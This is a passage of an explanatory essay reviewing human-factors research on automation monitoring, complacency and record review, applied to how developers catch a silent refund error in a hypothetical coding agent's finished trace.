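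The two pilots who missed the ice while flying by hand seem to have corrected the pitch again and again without realising it, even though those corrections were a sign of the ice. When the autopilot was flying, its corrections moved the control column, and the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds sooner on average than the others. Pilots appear to have chosen where to put their hands, so the more alert ones may have been more likely to hold the column. Still, someone who is not in control can apparently get some of the same evidence by following the corrections closely.

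Rouse's second condition depends on what else a person is doing. In a 1980 experiment, Wickens and Kessel gave people a second task while they detected faults. Gawron reports that mental arithmetic made watchers worse at detecting faults but a second tracking task did not, whereas people in control got worse with the tracking task instead. Micalizzi likewise found that watching for failures competed with perceiving things in a second task but not with responding to them. Watching uses the same mental resources as reading and thinking, so a developer who follows an agent's run while writing a design document is poorly placed to notice a fault.

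### What watchers lose

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris studied which part of situation awareness suffers when people leave decisions to a program, which detection times do not show. They used a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. Depending on the condition, people decided alone, received advice, approved the program's choice, could veto it, or had no say. When the program failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide for themselves. Their understanding of the information (level 2) had also declined, but their perception of it (level 1) had not. The loss was smaller when people kept some control. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was that people received answers instead of working them out.

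If the same is true of traces, a developer who has left the work to an agent may notice the `refunds` table without realising what it means for `total`. Testing what reviewers remember from a trace would not reveal this weakness. However, Endsley and Kiris measured how people took over after a failure, and a reviewer of a finished trace has more time to work out the meaning.

Students learning from an unfamiliar program may also be unusually passive. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, have years of practice at keeping track of aircraft. In the 1990s, the American aviation authority was considering letting pilots choose more of their own routes while controllers mostly monitored. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, had working controllers either manage simulated traffic as usual or only monitor it. When monitoring, the controllers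 answered questions about the situation more slowly and remembered the positions of fewer aircraft. Heavier traffic made their answers much slower when they were monitoring, but not when they were in control.

The controllers did not notice this. They reported that monitoring was easier and that their awareness was just as good. People can lose track of a system without realizing it, so asking reviewers whether they are keeping up with an agent's work may be misleading. But Willems and Truitt measured awareness, and a controller who is slightly less aware might still spot every dangerous situation.

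In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested how well 18 air traffic controllers spotted aircraft on course to come too close. The controllers handled simulated traffic under the proposed rules, sometimes with active control and sometimes only monitoring. They did worse when they were only monitoring and when traffic was heavy. Metzger and Parasuraman recommended leaving responsibility for keeping aircraft apart with the controllers. This is stronger evidence that watching impairs detection than the student experiments provide, because the participants were professionals doing something close to their normal job. The traffic kept moving while they watched, so the finding applies most directly to developers who follow agents live.

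People can also miss faults because they trust a machine to do the checking. Parasuraman's laboratory studied this with a simulated flight in which people kept a target centred, balanced fuel between tanks and were responsible for a set of engine gauges. Gawron reports that people found 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the gauges themselves. When a program monitored the gauges and people had to catch what it missed, they found less than 40%. The figure for pilots was under 60%.

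The drop in these numbers is mainly evidence of complacency, though it is often cited as evidence that people detect faults better when they control a system than when they watch it. In both conditions, the person watches gauges and presses a key when a pointer moves out of place. The conditions differ in whether a machine is also supposed to be monitoring the gauges. The drop is therefore relevant to a developer who skims a trace because 214 tests have passed.

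In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) examined what causes complacency. They gave 24 adults the same three tasks in ten-minute blocks, with 16 engine malfunctions in each block. For some people, a program caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block, and for others it caught 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. People with the alternating program soon found more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People with a steady program found far fewer, and whether it caught 14 or 9 made no significant difference.

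That last result is surprising because a program that misses 7 of 16 malfunctions obviously needs checking, so these people had no good reason to save effort by checking it less. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to people forming a fixed view of a machine that always behaves the same way, and then not revising it. When the experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used a steady program improved but never caught up with the others.

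*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the published version, covers two experiments with 40 people. The difference between steady and changing programs became substantial after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to look after, the difference did not appear, and they caught the program's failures very efficiently. So they could see the malfunctions, but missed them when other work competed for their attention. A reviewer who sets aside an hour to read one trace is closer to the people with a single task, while a developer who checks traces between other jobs, with several agents running, resembles the people who missed most of the malfunctions.

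Agents on routine work may fail far less often than these programs did. In a later experiment, the same laboratory had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People doing all three tasks were worse at detecting that failure than people who monitored the engine by hand, and they were more likely to detect it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

### Steering an agent

None of these people oversaw anything like an AI agent, so we can only apply Rouse's conditions to steering by analogy. The answer also depends on what steering involves, because approving a step is quite different from deciding what the step should be.

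When a developer presses a key to approve the shop agent's line of code at step 4, they see the same line that appears in the finished trace. The keypress gives them no feedback like the changed feel of a joystick, and because they did not choose the line, they have no expectation of how the shop's data should respond to it. Approval can still prevent harm, but it seems to add few cues for detecting faults beyond those in the trace.

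A reviewer of finished work can test a suspicion, which Kessel and Wickens' watchers could not do because they could not touch the control stick. For example, the reviewer can run the discount code with a made-up customer who has returned everything and see whether the discount still appears. This restores one of the three advantages of control, but it helps only a reviewer who already suspects something.

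Deciding how to do a task is more likely than watching to make people think about what the result should be. A developer who tells the agent how to calculate a customer's spending has to think about what counts as spending, and is then fairly likely to consider refunds. An experiment in ship supervision offers some support for this idea. José Kerstholt and Peter Passenier gave 30 maritime students one of two systems for diagnosing faults. One system worked out the diagnosis by itself, and the other required the students to enter values from the affected equipment. Both gave the same advice, but Gawron reports that students with the fully automatic system took more wrong actions. When the experimenters later removed the support, students who had entered the values approached problems in a more structured way. An agent could make the developer think in a similar way by asking one question before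 writing any code: "Should refunds count against the €500?" But the agent would first have to recognise that the question was open, and the shop agent did not recognise this.

Rouse's other condition, spare attention, is harder to meet. Answering one prompt takes little effort, but judging it properly means recalling what the agent has done so far and what the surrounding code does. This effort adds up over a long run, and the results from Anthropic's testers suggest that people respond by judging less. Deciding each step takes even more attention. A developer could probably make all the important decisions in a ten-step task such as the discount and still have attention left to question them, but nobody could do that for an agent that works through the night.

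Steering that gives developers more useful cues also takes more of their attention. A sensible compromise would be for developers to make the few decisions on which the result depends, such as what counts as spending, and leave the rest to the agent. Close involvement still carries a risk, because a developer who keeps nudging an agent past failing tests may, like the pilots who kept correcting for ice, deal with each symptom without asking why there are so many.

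The one-way transfer in Kessel and Wickens' experiment, from controlling to watching, is the most relevant finding for someone who has already given up steering. It suggests that a developer who has written refund code by hand will read the shop agent's trace better than one who has only reviewed such code, because experience teaches people which details matter. It also suggests that reading more traces is a poor substitute for that experience. But Kessel and Wickens tested former controllers on the same system, within three days after they last controlled it, so the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

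## Does the loss appear among experts in realistic work?

Experiments on controlling and watching mostly compare those two extremes. The lumberjack effect covers the whole range of automation. As the degree of automation rises, people do better while it works and worse when it fails. Agents that run unattended are near the top of that range, so if the effect holds for experts, even senior developers should be poor at catching an agent's rare mistakes. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether it does hold for experts, largely over one experiment in a simulated nuclear plant.

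### How strong the effect is

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a simple demonstration. People moved a simulated robotic arm past obstacles by hand, by hand with an on-screen line showing the best path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was correct for six trials. On the seventh, the experimenters supplied wrong coordinates, so the line ran into a table, and the hazard warning also failed. The autopilot produced the best results on the first six trials but the worst on the seventh. People who steered by hand with the line benefited somewhat when it was correct and lost little when it was wrong.

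In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues tested whether this pattern was general. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and once by how well people did. They counted two conditions as tied on performance unless they differed significantly.

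They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to +1. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation significantly improved performance, −1 if every step significantly worsened it, and 0 if there was no trend. For example, tau is about −0.82 if people who work by hand cope better with a breakdown than two groups with automation, and those two groups do equally well.

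| Measure | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistently performance changed, not how much, so we can't convert −0.34 into a share of faults that people missed. The result for awareness only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and the result for workload narrowly missed it.

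Onnasch and colleagues also looked separately at six experiments that compared automation that helps people understand a situation with automation that chooses what to do. Only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, and the average there was −0.90. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable once they stop choosing actions themselves, which would be bad news for anyone who delegates to agents. But both experiments tested students, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both.

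In these studies, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. People reviewing traces seldom face that. They are more like someone who follows a machine's bad advice without noticing that it is bad. Onnasch and colleagues counted that kind of error as a loss of situation awareness, and their evidence for such losses is weaker.

### The few experts in the pooled studies

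Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the effect, but they had only four experiments on people other than students, so they could hardly have detected a change. Jamieson and Skraaning were sceptical about these four because most of the correlations were zero.

A zero here only means that the experiment found no significant difference, which is common in small experiments. Mica Endsley pointed out in 2024 that one of the four experiments had six participants and another had three per condition, and that the results of both leaned towards the lumberjack effect. Both used military personnel, but not in their usual jobs.

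That leaves one experiment with air traffic controllers and one with commercial pilots. The controllers did better with a program that warned of conflicts between aircraft, as long as it worked. When it was unreliable, they did slightly worse than without it, but the difference was not significant. The table in the meta-analysis has no breakdown score for the pilots, but Onnasch and colleagues cite the experiment elsewhere as an example of automation that helped when it worked and did harm when it failed.

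Wickens also describes a later experiment in which 48 people who had worked in air traffic control used a program that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the program recommended a manoeuvre that sent an aircraft towards another one. Participants resolved far fewer conflicts on this first failure than when the advice was correct, although a display of the aircraft's altitudes reduced the loss. This failure is closer to what a trace reviewer faces than a breakdown is, because the program kept running but gave wrong advice. The experiment is evidence that experienced people can miss a machine's first mistake, but it did not test whether less automation would have helped them.

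### The nuclear simulator experiment

Jamieson and Skraaning wanted a test with experts doing realistic work. Their 2020 paper uses data from an experiment that colleagues had run in 2002, for a different purpose, in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. Eight three-person crews of licensed operators carried out operating procedures with the help of a computer system. Every crew used a manual version of the system and three versions that did progressively more.

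Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. One relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. The crew was supposed to compensate by closing a second valve, called a block valve. Later, a disturbance elsewhere in the plant, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown, brought the relief system into use again. The crew then had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

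Crews with more automation did not respond significantly more slowly or handle the fault significantly worse. Their workload did not fall, although the lumberjack effect also predicts that it would. Their measured situation awareness rose, contrary to the prediction, and the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores.

The operators themselves, however, reported more trouble cooperating with the automation and staying in the loop as it increased. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had already acknowledged in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that these ratings were consistent with the lumberjack effect.

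The same talk covers three other studies on nuclear simulators. In one, also from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how people dealt with failures, but most participants were engineers working alone. In another, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had dropped out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected losses were absent. This study adds little, because it did not include a less automated condition for comparison. For the third, from 1998, experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check this against records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done, and found that they could justify almost any classification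 by choosing a different formula. So in real work it can be hard even to tell which of two jobs is more automated.

### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues replied that it was not, mainly because the procedure system never failed. A valve failed instead, and a system that helps people run a plant might well help them deal with a broken valve. Endsley agreed with Wickens on most points but not on this one, since automation in real plants often has problems because something around it has broken.

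Endsley's view fits agents better. The shop agent did not break down either, but made a wrong assumption about a database that was working normally. In the nuclear experiment, the procedure system stopped when the valve stuck, so the crew had a clear sign of trouble, whereas the shop agent carried on and all its tests passed. We therefore learn little from the experiment about how experts deal with silent defects.

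The reported rise in awareness deserves little weight because the awareness measure is the weakest part of the study. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that by the end, operators may have worked out things they had missed earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve had occupied the crews throughout, that nobody has adequately validated any awareness measure for process control, and that the 2014 meta-analysis had included indirect measures too. They may be right about the other measures, but ratings given afterwards are still not evidence of what operators knew at the time.

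Wickens and colleagues also thought the paper gave too little weight to the operators' ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that operators might rate automation badly because it was new to them or because they disliked it. Such ratings are hard to interpret, and they can also miss a real loss. The air traffic controllers in Willems and Truitt's study reported no loss of awareness when they had one.

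An experiment with only eight crews can easily miss a real effect. In response, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios. They estimated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance (its statistical power) of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. It still showed no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This answers much of the objection, though the analysis could still have missed smaller effects. The psychologist Shayne Loft suggested using Bayesian statistics instead, which, unlike a high p-value, can measure how strongly the data favour no effect over some effect.

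The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. This matters for the lumberjack effect as a whole but hardly for the question about reviewers, which is what happens when something goes wrong.

Endsley's more serious objection was that every scenario contained a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews were probably expecting another. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that crews still differed widely in whether and when they found the solution. Randomising stops this expectation from systematically favouring one degree of automation, but at most one of the four scenarios could have surprised a crew. This matters because Wickens expects the effect to be largest the first time automation fails.

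In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their reply to Wickens, Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion. In the later exchange, they argued that the lumberjack effect is a universal prediction and that its supporters have to show it holds in realistic settings. Endsley regards it as a claim about probability, which a few experiments without the effect cannot refute. That reading makes the claim easier to defend but less useful to a manager who wants to know what will happen to a particular team.

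### What counts as a failure

The disagreement about the valve led to a broader one. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Many experiments simply switch a function off without explanation, which is only one way for automation to fail. They proposed three groups:

- **Elementary failures** are isolated faults in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
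- **Systemic failures** arise from the way the automation depends on other things, as when a faulty sensor feeds it wrong data or it operates in conditions its designers did not plan for.
- **Interaction breakdowns** come from a poor fit between the automation and its users, for example when it has hidden modes or gives misleading advice.

One of the fifteen commentaries the journal published, by Kanaan and Donmez, reviewed experiments on automated driving and found only two that used a systemic failure. This gap matters because in such a failure the machine may be doing exactly what its designers intended.

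Loft complained that the groups overlap, and the refund error could fit two of them. It could be a systemic failure, because the agent's reasoning contained a hidden flaw that mattered only when a customer returned something, or an interaction breakdown, because the agent's summary misled the developer. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, raises a related difficulty: the concept of automation failure runs into limits as the boundaries of the system expand. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, would rather researchers focus on how automation conveys its state to people, whether or not it has failed.

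Endsley objected that nobody had shown people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted this and said they were running simulator studies to find out. Until there are results, it is unclear how far experiments on machines that stop working apply to an agent that finishes its task but gets it wrong.

### What accidents can show

Endsley also argued that experts do lose track of automated systems, because aircraft have crashed that way. Endsley drew on Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), which lists 26 accidents and incidents between 1972 and 2013. By Endsley's count, 58% involved crews who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. In 27%, crews were confused about what the automation was doing, and in 36% they had trouble operating it. Some cases fall into more than one group.

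In one of them, an Airbus A310 took off from Bucharest in heavy snow in March 1995. The right throttle jammed at take-off power while the left one slowly moved back to idle. The aircraft banked further and further left, but the crew made only small corrections until seconds before it hit the ground.

Cases like this are good evidence that trained professionals can fail to act on a growing problem while automation is engaged. To know how often this happens, we would also need to know how many such problems crews faced, including the ones they caught. Fifteen missed problems would be a high failure rate if 20 crews had faced one, but a very low rate if 20,000 had. Accident records rarely include crews who caught a problem in time. To attribute the failures to automation, we would also need the same figures for crews flying by hand.

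Gawron's table is also a list of examples rather than a representative sample. Most of it comes from a 1996 report by the American aviation authority, and only two of the 26 events happened after that year. The entry for one of these, a Boeing 737 that ran off a runway in Chicago in 2005, mentions only that the pilot was late in using reverse thrust. So Endsley's 58% applies only to this collection of cases and can't be generalized to pilots.

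Confidential reports from pilots include some problems that never led to an accident, but they may miss problems the pilots didn't notice. The 1996 report found that pilots had lost track of the autopilot's mode in only 6% of the reports it analysed, and suggested this might be because "it is difficult to report what one is not aware of".

*A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) was more systematic, using American accident records from 1983 to 1999. It found that mechanical problems contributed significantly to the total number of accidents and automation problems did not. This helps balance lists of striking cases, but it is weak evidence that automation is harmless. The analysis seems to rest on only 16 yearly totals, and investigators may record a pilot's error as the cause without asking whether automation contributed to it.

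### What this means for experienced developers

None of these researchers tested software developers, but their evidence is enough to reject the idea that experience makes people immune to this loss. Professional controllers spotted fewer conflicts when they only monitored traffic, and people with similar experience made mistakes when a reliable program first gave bad advice. A company should not assume that seniority alone will enable its developers to catch an agent's mistakes.

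Nobody knows how much a senior developer's detection rate will drop if they hand over more of their work. The 2014 meta-analysis doesn't answer this, because it measured consistency and relied mostly on students. The drop could be small for some kinds of fault. The nuclear crews knew their work, had colleagues beside them and faced a fault that stopped the procedure. A developer in a similar position, whose agent halts because a file is missing, will probably cope well even after steering very little. The refund error is more like the bad advice given to the controllers, because the work continues and looks fine.

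Experience also has to be with the system the agent is working on. A developer with twenty years of experience who has never worked on the shop's checkout may be less likely to think of refunds than a junior colleague who has worked on it for six months.

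## Can a record read afterwards replace having been in control?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the system kept running while people tried to work out whether something was wrong. A finished trace doesn't change, which removes two of the reasons why people outside the loop do badly. One is time pressure. The other is lost information. A person who looks away from a live display may never find out what it showed, but a reviewer can still read the output of step 1 in the trace a week later.

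Three other causes remain. A reader who did not choose the steps has only weak expectations of what each should produce, and so is rarely surprised. The reader may also have a poor mental model of the system. Finally, after many clean traces, the reader may see little reason to look closely at the next one.

If this is right, a record should help most with faults that anyone would recognise on sight, and least with faults that a person has to suspect first. The closest human-factors experiments used recordings, replays and logs of aircraft and drones, not agent traces.

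### Watching a recording

In the 1990s the American aviation authority had a system that could replay recorded radar pictures and radio conversations together. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, used it to show 20 working controllers in Atlanta 14 real errors in which a colleague had let aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Each recording covered the ten minutes before the error. The playback stopped two minutes before the error and again when it happened. Each time, the screen went blank and the controllers filled in a map from memory.

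On average, about 13 aircraft were on the screen, and the controllers remembered two thirds of them. For those, they knew the altitude 60% of the time, the heading 48% and the speed 28%. They did better on what mattered most, identifying 86% of the pairs that were too close or soon would be. But in 8 of the 14 cases, at least one of the controllers watching did not see the error as it happened.

Endsley and Rodgers suspected that passive watching was partly to blame. They had no group in active control, so they compared their figures with a 1991 study in which trainees controlled simulated traffic. The trainees knew 73% of altitudes, 82% of headings and 53% of speeds. These differences are large, and we would normally expect trainees to do worse than qualified controllers. However, the traffic was different in the two studies. The Atlanta recordings were unusually busy, and controllers remembered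 less about each aircraft when there were more of them, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Another comparison in the same report favors the people who watched afterwards. In 8 of the 12 cases where it was recorded whether the original controller knew the error was happening, the controller did not. Most of the people who later watched those recordings did see it. This suggests that someone who does not share the controller's mistaken belief has a better chance of noticing the error. In two of the eight cases, for example, the controller had not noticed that a pilot read an instruction back wrongly. The comparison does not show that watching is better than controlling, because the sample contains only situations that the person in control got wrong, and because Endsley and Rodgers asked the watchers directly which aircraft were too close.

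The controllers watched a recording, but they could not pause or rewind it, and they answered from memory. Their poor recall of headings is therefore weak evidence about reviewers who can look at a heading again.

Controllers also take over ongoing situations from one another, after a briefing from the person who is leaving. Endsley and Rodgers cite an analysis covering three and a half years, in which deficient briefings contributed to 3% of errors. This low figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors happened soon after a handover and how good the briefings usually were.

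### Replays and change logs

People who return to a task after an interruption also have to catch up on events they did not see. In 2005 St. John, Smallman and Manes, in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, compared five ways of helping them. Thirty-five people watched a map of about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an aircraft turning towards their ship. Five times in each 15-minute session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. Each person had one of these displays:

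- the map alone
- the map with a button that replayed the missed period at 20 times normal speed
- the same replay, with red markers on aircraft as they changed
- red markers on the live map, without a replay
- a change log called CHEX, a table listing the time, the aircraft and the kind of change, in which selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map

Smallman and St. John report in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* that people found about 60% of the changes with either the map alone or the plain replay, nearly 80% with the marked replay, and all of them with the change log. People were also slower to report changes with the plain replay than with no aid. Those with markers on the live map missed few changes but made the most false reports, because they could see that an aircraft had changed but often had to guess how.

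St. John and Smallman (2006) argue in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that the plain replay failed because people still had to find the changes by eye. People with only the map missed up to 48% of the changes that happened while the screen was blank, and 30% of those that happened in front of them. Even a replay that fully made up for the interruption would therefore leave about 30% of the changes unnoticed. People using the plain replay did not seem to realise how little it helped. They pressed the replay button more than 30 times a session, as often in the last session as in the first.

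This replay was crude, though. It compressed a two-minute gap into six seconds, and the live situation kept changing in the meantime. The result is a stronger argument against skimming a trace than against reading one.

The change log's perfect score also needs careful interpretation, because the experimenters had decided beforehand which changes were significant and their software detected every one, so people could read the answers off the table. A similar log of the shop agent's work would accurately list the new function that adds up `total`, but not the refund error, because nobody had defined "forgot about refunds" as an event to detect. St. John and Smallman divide recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for the interruption, recalling what one was doing, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean. A log does most of the third stage, but a reviewer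 who misses the refund error has usually failed at the fourth.

A log can harm performance when people are busy. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) gave a version of CHEX to students who also had to judge each aircraft's threat level and schedule missiles against it. These students detected fewer changes and reported a higher workload than students without the log. When detecting changes was the only task, the log helped. Students could also look straight at a change without noticing it, so a record of where a reviewer looked would not prove that they had understood what they saw.

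Replays might work better if people could choose where to stop. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) tested this with nine students who supervised four simulated drones and left the room for about two minutes at a time. All of them could read a message history. Some also had a timeline with bookmarks that showed the map as it was at each selected event. Others could use the bookmarks or play back a stretch at ten times normal speed. Students with either kind of timeline reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for the rest. They also made somewhat better decisions when only one action was appropriate, but the p-value of 0.102 was just above the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.1.

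In one of the harder situations, a threat had appeared on a drone's route. The current map showed where the threat was, and the record showed that it was moving south, so the drone should go round to the north. A record can contain essential information that the present state does not. But the students with timelines did not make significantly better decisions in the harder situations. The timeline may not have helped, or nine people may have been too few to tell.

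Two later studies of timelines for mission commanders disagree. *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) found no significant benefit among 12 participants. Only two of them selected anything on the timeline, which was on a tablet away from the main wall displays. Most said they relied on comparing the map with what they remembered. *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) reported that a timeline on a side display made people recover faster and more accurately. The position of the screen may affect whether people open a record, and so whether it helps them.

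These studies apply only loosely to traces. The participants were catching up on a moving situation so they could go back to monitoring or managing it, and they knew what sort of event to look for. Most changes were visible on the map, whereas the refund error is a wrong belief about what a column contains. The studies give good reason to doubt that people will find something merely because a record contains it, but they don't show how often a developer with an hour available would find a false assumption in ten steps of text.

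### Knowing how it turned out

A reviewer also knows the result, unlike a person in control. This knowledge can distort judgement through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiment in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated from the passage how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read no outcome. Each of four other groups also read a sentence reporting a different outcome as true, so three of the four reports were false. Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read the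 false report that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% from those who read no outcome. In all 24 comparisons across several such events, students gave an outcome a higher chance when they had read that it happened, by about 11 percentage points on average.

The students also rated how relevant each statement in the passage was. One statement was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who had read that the British won gave it an average rating of 5.8, and those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.1. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known.

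Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a successful replication from 2021 with 890 people and two more recent failures. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an effect of about the original size. People gave the actual outcome a 61% chance when judging in hindsight and 50% when told to judge as if in foresight. Even people who had first judged in hindsight lowered their estimates by about ten points when later given the foresight instruction. So people may be better at setting an outcome aside than Fischhoff thought, at least when asked. The bias also takes several forms that need not occur together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people misremembered their own forecasts as closer to what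 happened, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had before.

Because of this bias, anyone who reads the trace of the Philadelphia tip today, knowing that the tip was false, will probably overestimate how easily a reviewer would have caught it on 19 July. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". A company that investigates only its known failures may also conclude that its reviewers will surely notice the next one.

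When the reported result is good, warning signs can look irrelevant. A reviewer who has just read "all tests passing" may treat the `refunds` table as a detail of the database, much as students who had read of a Gurkha victory gave less weight to the British officers' caution. Fischhoff's false reports also had an effect, so an agent's summary can colour how a reviewer reads the earlier steps even if the summary is wrong.

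Outcome bias is a related tendency to judge a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with students who read about medical decisions and gambles, including how each turned out. The students had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good, even though those the researchers asked said results should not count.

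Judging a decision by its result is reasonable when someone cannot see how the decision was made. Good results are some evidence of good decisions, but often weaker evidence than they feel. Suppose 2% of the customers who get the shop's discount have returned too much to deserve it, and a manager checks ten discounts at random. All ten will be correct about 82% of the time even though the code is wrong. A manager who started out 50% sure that step 3 was right should be only about 55% sure after ten clean checks. The 214 passing tests should not change the manager's opinion of step 3, because they would have passed whether or not it was right. A reviewer with the trace can examine step 3 directly, and has less need to infer its quality from the result.

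### The shop trace with two readers

Suppose one developer steered the discount task by deciding how the agent should calculate spending, and a colleague who took no part reads the trace the next day. Both can read the same ten steps, but they need different things to notice the mistake.

| Step | What the developer who steered needs | What the colleague needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the list of tables includes `refunds` | To remember what they decided about refunds | To know or guess that the shop may record refunds separately from orders |
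| 3: the agent writes that `total` is what the customer paid after refunds | To compare this with what they know about the column | To doubt a confident statement and open the `refunds` table, which the agent never did |
| 4: the code adds up `total` | To see that the subtraction they expected is missing | To work out what the code should do before accepting what it does |
| 6: none of the test customers has returned anything | To look for the case they had in mind | To think of returns without a prompt |

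The entries in the developer's column hold only if the developer thought about refunds during the run. If they did, the mistake is easy to find, because the code does not match what they intended. If they didn't, step 3 matches what they already assumed, and they may read it less critically than a stranger would. They are then like the controllers who did not know they were making an error, and the colleague may be the better reviewer.

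The colleague has the advantage of time and can spend a minute opening the `refunds` table without the delay causing any harm, but they first need a reason to open it. Someone who once built a refund system might have a reason as soon as they see the table's name, and for that person the trace could replace having steered. It probably could not for a colleague who would have learned about refunds only by working out the calculation. That colleague would do better to write down what should count as spending before reading how the agent calculated it, and to read the summary last.

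## How well developers find faults in work an agent has finished

Researchers have begun to directly study developers who review agents' work, by interviewing them and by planting faults in code that agents have written. These developers often miss silent defects, even when they check the code and feel sure of it. Few of the studies include anyone who did the work by hand, so it is harder to tell whether developers miss these defects because they stopped steering.

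### How developers say they check

In July and August 2025, Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 developers who used agents in their jobs, most of them daily. Thirteen had been programming for at least seven years. Their paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describes four forms of oversight:

- Before handing over a task, developers set limits, for instance by listing things the agent must never delete.
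- They planned with the agent, splitting the work into small pieces and sometimes writing the crucial lines themselves.
- Occasionally, they watched the run.
- Afterwards, they reviewed the result by reading the changed code, running tests or asking another model to judge it.

The interviewers asked about the time before, during and after a run, so this division partly reflects their questions. Even so, developers who no longer approve each step may still make some of the decisions. Someone who rejects a plan or writes the crucial lines has had to think about what the agent should do, and that thinking is the part of steering most likely to help them find a fault later.

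Few of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied followed a run closely. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning, and the rest only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because these developers gave their agents small tasks that ended quickly. People who give agents tasks that run overnight may behave differently.

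The developers talked about reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight. They found it hard because they had not written the code. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size, and another compared reading an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting. When the agent fixed one problem, the developers felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else.

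The developers used four shortcuts to save effort. They judged the agent's plan instead of its work, assuming it had followed the plan. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code, the summary and the agent's explanations, looking for anything odd. They trusted the agent when it used languages or libraries they did not know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

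A reviewer using all four shortcuts would still miss the shop agent's refund error. A plan to add up each customer's orders sounds right, the tests pass, and nothing in the summary looks odd. A reviewer who doesn't know the shop's database has no reason to question step 3. Combining several of these shortcuts may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

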